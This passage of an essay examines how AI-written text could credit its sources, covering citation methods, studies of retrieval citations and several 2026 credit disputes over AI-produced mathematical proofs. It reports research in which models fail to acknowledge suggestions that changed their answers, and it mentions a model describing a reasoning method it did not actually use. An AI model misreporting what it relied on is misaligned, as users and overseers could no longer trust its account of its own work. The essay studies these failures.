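Active indexing was a large improvement, but in every row at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. The true figures may be slightly better for the last two rows, where the researchers accepted only the document behind the question, even if another one supported the answer. The extra text was also seven times as long as the original documents, which would mean more than 100 trillion extra tokens for a corpus of 15 trillion. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources, and scholarly papers would be an obvious choice.

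A learned citation doesn't necessarily name the document from which the model learned the fact. Huang and colleagues asked the model for the date of Copenhagen's last basketball game of the 2023 season. It gave the right date but cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen, which doesn't give that date. The date came from an invented document called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". Presumably the model learned the date there and then picked a title that seemed to fit the question.

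But the model wasn't always guessing from titles. In a separate test using only invented documents, the researchers picked the questions for which the right title was least obvious. On average, hundreds of other titles were closer in meaning to the question and answer than the correct one, yet 40 per cent of the model's citations were correct.

This is good evidence that a model can learn which document contains a fact. But both studies scored a citation by whether the document supported the answer or matched the expected source, not by whether the answer would change without that document. This made little difference in Khalifa and colleagues' corpus, because each fact appeared in only one document. If ten papers contain Smith's idea, a model could cite any of them and appear to be right. Identifiers would at least help if the training copy of her paper lacked her name, because they would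 still lead back to the paper.

### Separating the data by owner

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, made a model from parts that different data owners can train separately. Many large models already contain parallel components called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train all the experts together. FlexOlmo works differently:

1. The developers train a public model on data that anyone may use.
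2. Each owner takes a copy, adds an expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, using the owner's private data.
3. The developers combine the experts in one model.

For each token, the model adds up the results from the experts the router has chosen:

output = sum of (router's weight for an expert × that expert's output)

Deleting a data owner's expert and router entry completely removes the effect of that owner's private data, because no other expert learned from it. This is strictly true only if the developers skip an optional step that retunes the router. Anyone with the model can therefore measure a whole dataset's leave-one-out effect without retraining, by running the same prompt with and without its expert. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

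The loss of quality was modest. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. A conventional model with the same kind of design scored 46.3 when trained with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 when trained on the same data with twice the computation.

The main limitation for Smith is that only whole datasets can be removed. Each owner's expert trained on 50 billion tokens, as much text as 5 million papers the length of hers. *FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the approach to smaller modules, which might suit a single publisher, but one paper is probably too little text to train a useful module. The researchers also chose datasets that didn't overlap. If Smith's publisher withdrew its module, the model could still have her idea from restatements in the text used to train the other modules.

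Another design, PRISM, keeps a record inside each prediction. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, changed only the last part of the model, where it turns its internal activity into scores for the possible next tokens. PRISM compares the activity with a collection of learned patterns, called prototypes, and uses the few that match best:

token scores = contributions of the active prototypes + a remainder

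Training keeps each prototype close to the activity that real passages produce, so an investigator can look up the passages nearest to it. Ley and colleagues report that this makes attribution about 500 times faster than standard gradient methods using the same amount of memory. Their largest model had 1.6 billion weights, and their models' average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models. However, each prototype represents a group of similar passages. The layers that produce the activity are the same as in an ordinary model, so any influence on them is still diffuse.

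### Marker strings

An author can't redesign ChatGPT, but she can prepare her own work for a later membership test. Suppose Smith generates 100 random strings of characters, picks one by lot and hides it in the online copy of her next paper. She keeps the other 99 private. Once a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 100 strings. If the model never trained on the hidden string, that string is no more likely than the others to have the lowest loss:

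probability of a false positive = 1 ÷ (number of private strings + 1)

Here that is 1 in 100. Ordinary membership tests need similar texts that couldn't have been in the corpus, and such texts are hard to find. Smith's private strings solve that problem.

The developer's filters might also delete a string of gibberish, and a model that trained on it only once might retain too little to detect. A publisher could repeat one string across thousands of articles, but Smith would need to get hers into many pages. She would also need the probability the model assigns to each token. Her 1975 paper may have entered the training data long before she could mark it, and anyone who paraphrased the new paper would leave the string out. As with other membership tests, a positive result wouldn't link the paper to any particular output.

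### Pages read and pages cited

Retrieval is the working alternative, but products don't always show users every page they fetch. The Social Science Research Council study of about 14,000 answers, which Ilan Strauss and colleagues published in a journal in 2026, compared the relevant pages a system read with the pages it cited. For a typical question, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar each left about three relevant pages uncited.

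OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost no gap, but Strauss and colleagues think this is because its logs left out pages it had read. About 7 per cent of its citations were to pages that didn't appear in the logs. The logs also recorded no search for 24 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 34 per cent of Gemini's, even though both models were in search mode.

Strauss and colleagues describe the gap between pages read and pages cited as exploitation, which seems too strong as a general description. Scholars also read papers they don't cite, and some of the uncited pages may have added nothing to the answer. But the size of the gap depends on how companies build their products. On the same questions, reading one more page led to between 0.19 and 0.45 more citations, depending on the version of the model.

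### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A program can do much of this checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes one that pairs each claim in a report with its citation, fetches the cited page and compares the claim with it. It's harder to find out where a mistake came from, because research tools often pass information through several models, or agents. One agent might search, a second might write notes, and a third, the orchestrator, might turn the notes into a report.

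In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, only 3.8 per cent of the extracts copied from web pages had lost important context, but 70.8 per cent of the sentences in the research notes contained a mistake, such as an unsupported statement or a missing citation. Of the errors that reached the final reports, 84.7 per cent began with the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. A language model checked the sentences, and its verdicts matched those of human judges for 76 per cent of a sample of 50.

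*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research tools should link every key claim to specific evidence, since even a full record of what an agent did, including its searches, may not show which source supports which claim.

### Whether the model used the page

A citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited page to write its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write the sentence without using any retrieved page, then cite one that agrees. They estimated that up to 57 per cent of the citations in their experiment were added to answers in this way.

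van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple factual questions, sometimes with a relevant document and sometimes with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two cases. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's activity at the answer itself, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model that favoured citing by 20 per cent, they restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. In this small model, then, the process that adds a citation is at least partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

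A direct way to test whether a retrieved page mattered is to remove it and ask the model again. This measures the leave-one-out effect of a page in the model's input, and it requires only a few more answers because the weights stay the same. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used this test to study whether models can report what they relied on. They gave models a question and a suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it.

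They tested eleven leading models with suggestions from a user, not with retrieved pages. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 per cent, but it also credited the suggestion in 23 per cent of the cases where it had made no difference. To combine the two kinds of error, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

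balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

For GPT-5.5 this is (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66, the best result of the eleven. Guessing would score 0.50.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own answers, after correcting the statements of reliance to match the results of the removal test. The models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training that included retrieved passages improved the models' reports about those passages too, but training on user suggestions alone worsened their reports about other kinds of information. Models can therefore learn to report their reliance on a source much better than they do by default, at least for short factual answers.

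The removal test, like other tests of this kind, has trouble with redundant causes. If a model would have given the same answer from memory, the test counts the page as making no difference, even if the model took the answer from it.

### What the model brings to a search

A system with a search tool still depends on its weights at every stage. They affect whether it searches and what it searches for. MS-Agent, another research system that Hirsch and colleagues tested, writes its plan before searching the web, so the ideas in that plan can come only from its instructions and its training. Once the system has some pages, its weights also affect which ones it treats as important and how it connects them. It may also add facts from memory, which Hirsch and colleagues would count as unsupported even if they were true.

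Suppose ChatGPT learned Smith's sequence of ideas in training, and a user asks it for a paragraph with sources. It might search for each step of the argument separately and find a good recent article on each. Every citation could be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because each article supports a sentence and affected how the model wrote it. But Smith contributed the way the steps fit together, and that came from the model's weights. Removing the retrieved articles one at a time wouldn't reveal her influence.

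A model that could cite its training data as well as retrieved documents might name Smith. Huang and colleagues built models that combined citations from memory with citations to retrieved documents, and these generally did best whether the search results were good or poor. But most citations from memory were wrong in their main tests, so the user would have to look up Smith's paper to check the citation.

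## Disputes over credit for AI-written mathematics in 2026

Smith's case is hypothetical, but in 2026 several mathematicians made complaints similar to the one she might make. AI systems had begun to solve famous open problems, and some of the proofs used ideas that people had already published or discussed with a chatbot. Hardly anyone disputes that the results are correct. These proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The disputes are about where the ideas came from and who deserves credit, so they give some sense of how much anyone can find out about the sources of a real AI output.

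### A missing reference in sphere packing

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean versions.

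One result concerns how tightly equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Nobody knows the greatest possible density, so mathematicians look for upper limits on it. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies developed a method that turns this into a search for functions. Any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit, and mathematicians look for functions that give smaller ones. Astra's proof lowers the best known limit. It uses the Mellin transform, a standard tool that rewrites a function in terms of powers of its variable, to study these functions.

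Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, read OpenAI's paper on 3 August. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says he is deeply impressed by the result, but he objects that OpenAI presented the use of the Mellin transform as the first new idea in the work. The transform had already appeared prominently in a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote and OpenAI didn't cite. He noticed the problem by the second page, and a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first result.

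He put the complaint more strongly in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, arguing that OpenAI was "running roughshod" over earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this "points to research misconduct". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper that week. On 16 August Miller added to his statement that OpenAI still hadn't answered him.

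The 2016 paper came first, as anyone can check by comparing the two papers. It is much harder to tell whether Astra got the step from it. Miller says that OpenAI surely trained its models on the paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity. He is probably right about the training, since the paper had been free to read online for ten years. But Astra may instead have applied a standard tool to a well-known method without any help from Miller's paper. Astra could also have found the paper by searching, although OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it had a search tool.

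OpenAI could use a gradient estimate to investigate whether the paper influenced Astra or, at great expense, retrain the model without the paper. But the manuscript should have cited Miller and his collaborator even if Astra had never trained on their work, because they had published the step first.

OpenAI also released Astra's account of how it arrived at each proof, which Miller calls scientifically crucial. The account is less useful for finding sources, because OpenAI describes it as a reconstruction and a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by the method children learn at school, when it had used a different method.

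The charge of deliberate misconduct is weaker than that of a missing reference. The omission was careless, given how easy the paper was to find, but Miller offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the paper and left it out. He suggests that either OpenAI wasn't careful about citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right ones. He says he would like to believe the second explanation. Even if that is what happened, the people who prepared the manuscript could have run the same Google search.

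OpenAI's announcement discusses attribution only as a question of whether a person or a machine produced a proof. The company accepts responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Lean can check correctness, but not whether a step is new.

### Older theorems behind the non-sofic group

Another of the ten results resolved whether every group is sofic, a question that had been open for more than 25 years. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. Astra constructed the first known group that is not sofic.

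The Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, explains how the proof depends on the work of one of its researchers, Gábor Kun, and of Andreas Thom at the Dresden University of Technology:

1. Kun had proved that if finite graphs approximate a certain kind of group, small changes are enough to split them into expanders, which are networks that are hard to cut into separate pieces.
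2. Kun and Thom had proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander forces related groups to have strong finite approximations too.
3. Astra's proof adds a way to match up Kun's separate expanders and extract a single approximation that meets the conditions of the Kun–Thom theorem.
4. The proof then applies the theorem to a related group that doesn't have such approximations. This is a contradiction, so the group it started from can't be sofic.

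The first two steps come from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's manuscript properly cites both theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof, and the complaint was about the publicity. In its first press release, OpenAI said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which these papers contradicted. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, but that the company also had a "big PR machine" that didn't care about being fully accurate. OpenAI later changed the wording of the press release.

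Fournier-Facio says he found this by reading the proof as he would read one written by a person. Neither he nor Miller needed Astra's weights or training corpus, but both are specialists who already knew the relevant papers. This kind of check is less likely to work for an idea as obscure as Smith's.

### Two routes to a fluid that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without internal friction. For both, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Navier–Stokes question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official statement gives four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that blowup never happens, while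 C and D require an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

In September 2026, two teams announced results within about 12 hours of each other. One team was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They were working together privately with the help of several AI models. The other team was OpenAI. The dates come from the two sides' own accounts.

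| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They have a Lean-verified proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents prove blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
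| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean version and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Everyone agrees that the most important earlier work was by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the pair's strategy, which is to build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a flow that blows up. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize problem. Both teams found ways to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of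 the story.

OpenAI's agents could have learned the strategy in training or looked it up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the agents could read a cached copy of the internet. That copy may have included the pair's papers. If OpenAI recorded which pages the agents opened, it could check whether they opened those papers. But even if they did, they might have already known the strategy and opened them only for details.

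### Whether unpublished drafts reached OpenAI's model

Buckmaster's complaint concerns his work with Alpöge, which was not yet public. Throughout the project, they had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster wrote that hearing OpenAI's proof used a smooth force was "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* recounts that he asked OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him that the model didn't look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

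A separate dispute concerns authorship. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author. He also alleges that Bubeck asked him "Why would you ruin your career?" when he said he might go public. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it offered a concurrent release and a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority.

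OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force, and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. The company was more cautious about training in its first statement, where it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Any such influence would be indirect, and the names would have been removed before the text reached the model.

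The next day OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger denial, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes. OpenAI said it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected the system, through training or otherwise. That period includes the August breakthrough, which matters most, but not the earlier drafts, although the pair had been working together for most of a year. The denial also covers only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. The two statements are consistent, and together they leave open the possibility that older, less successful drafts gave the model some help.

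It isn't clear whether OpenAI's ordinary rules would have let it train on the drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

### How much the similarity proves

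OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly. In the Euler case, even the theorems differ, because OpenAI's agents found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", but Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this.

The difference helps OpenAI less than it seems to. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but the article also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the one that made Buckmaster suspicious, followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. A proof can also use someone's idea to reach a different theorem, as Astra did with the work of Kun and Thom.

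But the similarity isn't strong evidence of copying either. Both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so their methods would probably resemble each other even if neither team had influenced the other. OpenAI's choice of a smooth force also has an innocent explanation. The company says it gave the four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and two of those versions, including version C, allow a smooth force. A group working on version C had good reason to look at the published work on forced blowup.

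To find evidence of copying, a specialist would have to look for an unusual construction, a mistake or some other feature that appears in both the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof but not in the published literature. This wouldn't require access to the model, because the specialist would only be comparing written documents. Even a close match could be a coincidence if there are only a few ways to make the force smooth.

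The rumour was a different kind of influence. OpenAI admits that it began its effort because it had heard that someone else had solved Millennium problems. Such news suggests that a problem is within reach and worth the computing power. OpenAI put the cost of its effort at millions of dollars. Its agents first worked on several problems. After about 100 of the agents solved the Euler problem in some 50 hours, the company moved its agents to Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, worries that researchers will stop sharing promising directions if even a rumour can set off an effort on this scale. No method of tracing training data could detect this influence, because it acted on the people who decided what the model should work on.

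### What an audit could establish

Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, but as of early December 2026, no public audit appears to have followed. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help test whether anyone had told the agents about the pair's work. The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. An auditor with those messages could see when the smooth-force strategy first came up and whether an agent had just read a paper about it.

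An audit of the training data could clear OpenAI more easily than it could prove Buckmaster's suspicion. If the company's records showed that no training set had ever included the Codex sessions or any text another model had produced from them, then training couldn't have carried the pair's ideas into the proof. If a training set had included the sessions, the auditor would still have to find out whether they made a difference, and the available methods are unreliable even on much smaller models. The timing doesn't rule out influence through training, because OpenAI started training the new model after the pair's breakthrough and was still training it while the agents worked.

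### Thom's conversations with ChatGPT

Thom has a similar complaint about the non-sofic group, which extends beyond his published work. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he wrote on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on the expander matching problem. Matching the expanders is the step that Astra's proof added to Kun and Thom's theorems.

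Soon after the August announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether the conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could read them while it worked on the proof. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* gives Sellke's full reply on this point: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

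Thom argues that this answers only the question about direct access, and he now calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. His suspicion grew in September, when OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out some indirect benefit from Buckmaster and Alpöge's data, which raises the question of how Sellke had ruled it out for Thom. Sellke may have had good grounds, for example if someone had checked Thom's account or if Astra's training data ends before the relevant conversations. Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for the denial. The company had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck wrote about them on 10 September.

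His evidence is circumstantial. On 29 June he turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats, but this did not affect earlier conversations. He also says most researchers favoured a different approach to the problem, based on quantum games, so he was surprised that Astra took the same route as he had.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because Astra could have learned the route from the published Kun–Thom theorem. That theorem gives many expanders, while Kun's earlier theorem requires a single one. Anyone combining the two has to deal with this mismatch, so it would not be surprising if Astra and Thom had arrived at the same problem separately. A shared solution would be much better evidence, but the reports mention only that Thom and his colleague were working on the matching problem, not that they had solved it. Scientific American quotes Thom calling Astra's result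 "creative and at the same time elementary".

If Thom still has the conversations, he or another specialist could compare them with Astra's proof without OpenAI's help, looking for steps that appear in both but not in the published papers. It would hardly matter whether OpenAI had trained on the chats if there were no such steps, but its records of its training data would become much more important if there were several. Thom has not said that he can prove anything.

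### Elliptic curves found with Claude

The fourth dispute involves Anthropic's model, and Alpöge is on the other side of it. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists look for its rational points, the solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One point on this curve is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. Points can be combined by a rule to make new ones, and the rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the others. This curve has rank 1, because (3, 5) is enough. Curves of high rank are very hard to find.

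| Rank at least | Found by | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Elkies | 2006 |
| 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun | 2024 |
| 30 | Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude | 20 August 2026 |
| 31 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude | 23 August 2026 |
| 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li | 2026 |

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a page that sets the rank-30 problem as a test for AI, credits Claude together with Alpöge and Howell for the curves of rank 30 and 31. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) also credits them as the first to reach rank 31, but it lists a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun, which it dates to 2025. If that date is right, Elkies and Klagsbrun reached rank 30 first but didn't publish, so Alpöge and Howell have priority because they published first, as Yang and Mills do over Pauli.

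In October Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, one of the two mathematicians behind that paper, complained about how credit was handled. In a video quoted on Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), he said it was unfortunate that someone had needed to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to learn that the examples exploited the work of Elkies and Klagsbrun. He doesn't say in the quoted passage who did the reverse engineering or exactly what they found.

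Elkies's contribution to the field is clear. His main tool was a K3 surface, a geometric object that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, one for each value of a number t. In the slicing he used, almost every curve has rank at least 17, which makes the surface a good place to look for curves of exceptionally high rank. The curve at t = −9529/5471 has rank 28, which was his record. He and Klagsbrun returned to the same surface for their later search (Quanta Magazine, 2024). In *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17, I*, Elkies (2026) says that, as far as he knows, every curve of rank above 24 came from this surface until the summer of 2026.

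A finished curve contains some evidence of how it was found. Each elliptic curve has a j-invariant, a number calculated from its equation. The j-invariant of a slice of Elkies's surface depends on t, so an investigator can set it equal to the finished curve's j-invariant and solve for t. If no rational value of t works, the curve isn't one of the slices. Elkies checked the new curves and found that neither was in his family.

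Elkies's check rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that Claude only searched his published family for a curve he had missed. But Claude could still have searched a different slicing of the same surface, which the check didn't cover, or applied Elkies's search methods to a different surface. Elkies published a description of those methods in 2007, so Claude could have learned them in training or read about them during the work.

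Elkies had published a description of the surface but not its equation, whose coefficients run to about 800 digits, because he expected that others could reconstruct it from the description as a difficult exercise. Nobody did for almost twenty years. Then, in August 2026, a day before Alpöge and Howell's rank-30 curve appeared, Michael Rubinstein emailed him an equation for the surface he had worked out with the help of Claude and xAI's Grok. Elkies calls the timing a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that Alpöge and Howell used the equation.

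When Elkies wrote his paper on 25 August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method. If they published it, a number theorist could probably tell within a day how much of it came from Elkies and Klagsbrun. Their sessions with Claude would also show whether they had given it Elkies's papers or it had looked them up. If Claude had instead used his search methods from memory, the sessions might not mention him at all, but a specialist would recognise the methods and know whom to cite.

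## What researchers owe to sources they cannot identify

In the 2026 disputes, the people who complained knew about the proofs and could say which of their work was missing. Smith may never see the essay that repeats her argument, and its writers have never heard of her. Earp and colleagues argue that the essay may still wrong her.

### The argument from denied credit

Their argument starts from ordinary plagiarism. Most codes of conduct treat it as misconduct even when the copying was accidental, so bad intent can't be all that is wrong with it. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs. The plagiarist gets credit, and perhaps a job, without earning it, and the original author loses credit that she did earn. The argument then runs as follows:

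1. Cryptomnesia can cause both wrongs, even though the person who forgot the source is honest.
2. Taking an idea from ChatGPT can also cause both. Earp and colleagues call this AI-mediated cryptomnesia, although here the writers never knew the source in the first place.
3. The writers can correct the first wrong by disclosing what ChatGPT did. They could publish their prompts, the raw output and their edits, so that readers can see how little of the paragraph was theirs.
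4. Smith's name appears nowhere in that record, so she still gets no credit.
5. Honest and fully transparent writers can therefore still wrong her.

The third step is difficult because much of the work may lie in hundreds of prompts, and people may write less freely if they expect strangers to read every one. The full record could also reveal private information, few readers would get through it, and even a perfect record would not include Smith.

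A missing reference harms readers too. Suppose García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller corrected it in 1981. Readers who don't know that the argument is Smith's have no reason to look for García's or Müller's paper, and may repeat the error or waste time rediscovering it.

Earp and colleagues compare ChatGPT with the senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and forgot. If he presents her idea as his own, he takes some of the blame. A model can't take blame, so they say some of it falls on nobody. They call this a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias (2004) for harm without a suitable agent to blame.

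The gap is probably smaller than they suggest. A colleague who has honestly forgotten a paper deserves little blame either, so little blame is lost when a model takes his place. The model also has makers, who decided to train it without tracking sources. Whoever is to blame, if someone tells the writers about Smith, they can add a reference to the online version or ask the journal for a correction.

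Scale is a better reason to treat the two cases differently. A forgetful colleague advises a few dozen people, but a model that has learned Smith's argument could give it to thousands, each of whom might publish it as new.

People may fairly often reuse an idea after forgetting where they heard it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes people who hear an idea, forget the conversation and then "rediscover" the idea. He compares this to a model that has the conversation in its training data. Juhász always thinks twice before discussing unfinished work.

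### If the model would have produced the idea anyway

Earp and colleagues base Smith's claim on her influence, so they think the claim is stronger when that influence is more likely. Jones (2005), their example of a well-known paper in a niche field, probably contributed to an output that repeats its main ideas, so leaving it out is a more direct wrong than leaving out Smith.

This gives Jones, whom many people already cite, a stronger claim to the citation than Smith, even though Smith needs it more. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that misattribution does the most harm to scholars who already get too little credit. Research led by women, for example, tends to get fewer citations than comparable research led by men.

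Treating Smith's claim only as a debt causes the trouble, because a debt requires influence and most of the other harms in the argument don't. If ChatGPT reached the idea independently, the writers still didn't think of it themselves, so they would still get undeserved credit. Readers would still miss García and Müller. Smith would lose only the complaint that somebody had used her work. She would still have published first, and under the custom that 4gravitons describes, priority counts even if someone later rediscovers the idea independently.

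Likewise, if the colleague had never read Smith and had thought of the idea himself, the writers should thank him for it and cite her for publishing it first. If they used ChatGPT, they should disclose that instead of thanking it. They can't tell whether Smith influenced the paragraph, but they don't need to know, because they should find her work and cite it either way.

### Whether a search would find Smith

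The most practical answer is therefore to treat AI-written text as a draft, search the literature for its ideas, and cite whoever published them first. Researchers can do this without access to the model, and it works whether the model drew on the earlier source or reached the same idea independently. The main objection is that the search may fail, especially if Smith used different terms from the ones in the paragraph.

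Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether specialists could find such sources. They gave 13 experts in language processing a total of 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier researchers had released to demonstrate their systems. The experts had to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi counted a document as plagiarised if its method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, or if it combined large parts of two or three papers without credit.

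The researchers then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the documents. Including the cases where no author could be reached raises the figure to 36 per cent. In one confirmed case, every step of the proposal had a counterpart in a published paper, but the proposal used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in an earlier study had missed this, probably because they were rating the proposals for novelty, not looking for sources.

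The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the people who wrote the earlier papers thought the similarity was much weaker than the expert did. It is also hard to tell from the results where a matching method came from. The system that wrote the new proposals began by fetching papers on the topic, so the method could have come from one of those papers or from the model's training, or the match could be a coincidence. The experts did find out who had published the method first, which is all the writers in Smith's case would need.

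Automatic detectors did much worse. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals, then asked two models whether each proposal was a copy. The table shows the percentage the models caught.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its true source | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 68.5 | 51.3 |
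| The proposal alone | 32.7 | 1.3 |

The models usually recognised a copy when given the original, so finding the original was harder. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used by many universities, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi tested on them. A clean Turnitin report is therefore almost no evidence that an AI-written argument is new.

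Those models date from 2024, and newer tools can do far better. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested several novelty checks on 380 known ideas in disguise. ClaimNov caught 367 and CoI-Agent caught 368. They wrongly rejected only 1.5 and 3.8 per cent, respectively, of a set of ideas that researchers later published. The other checks gave many more false alarms. The check in AI-Scientist-v2, a system for automating research, rejected 39 per cent of those ideas, and ResearchAgent's rejected 98.5 per cent.

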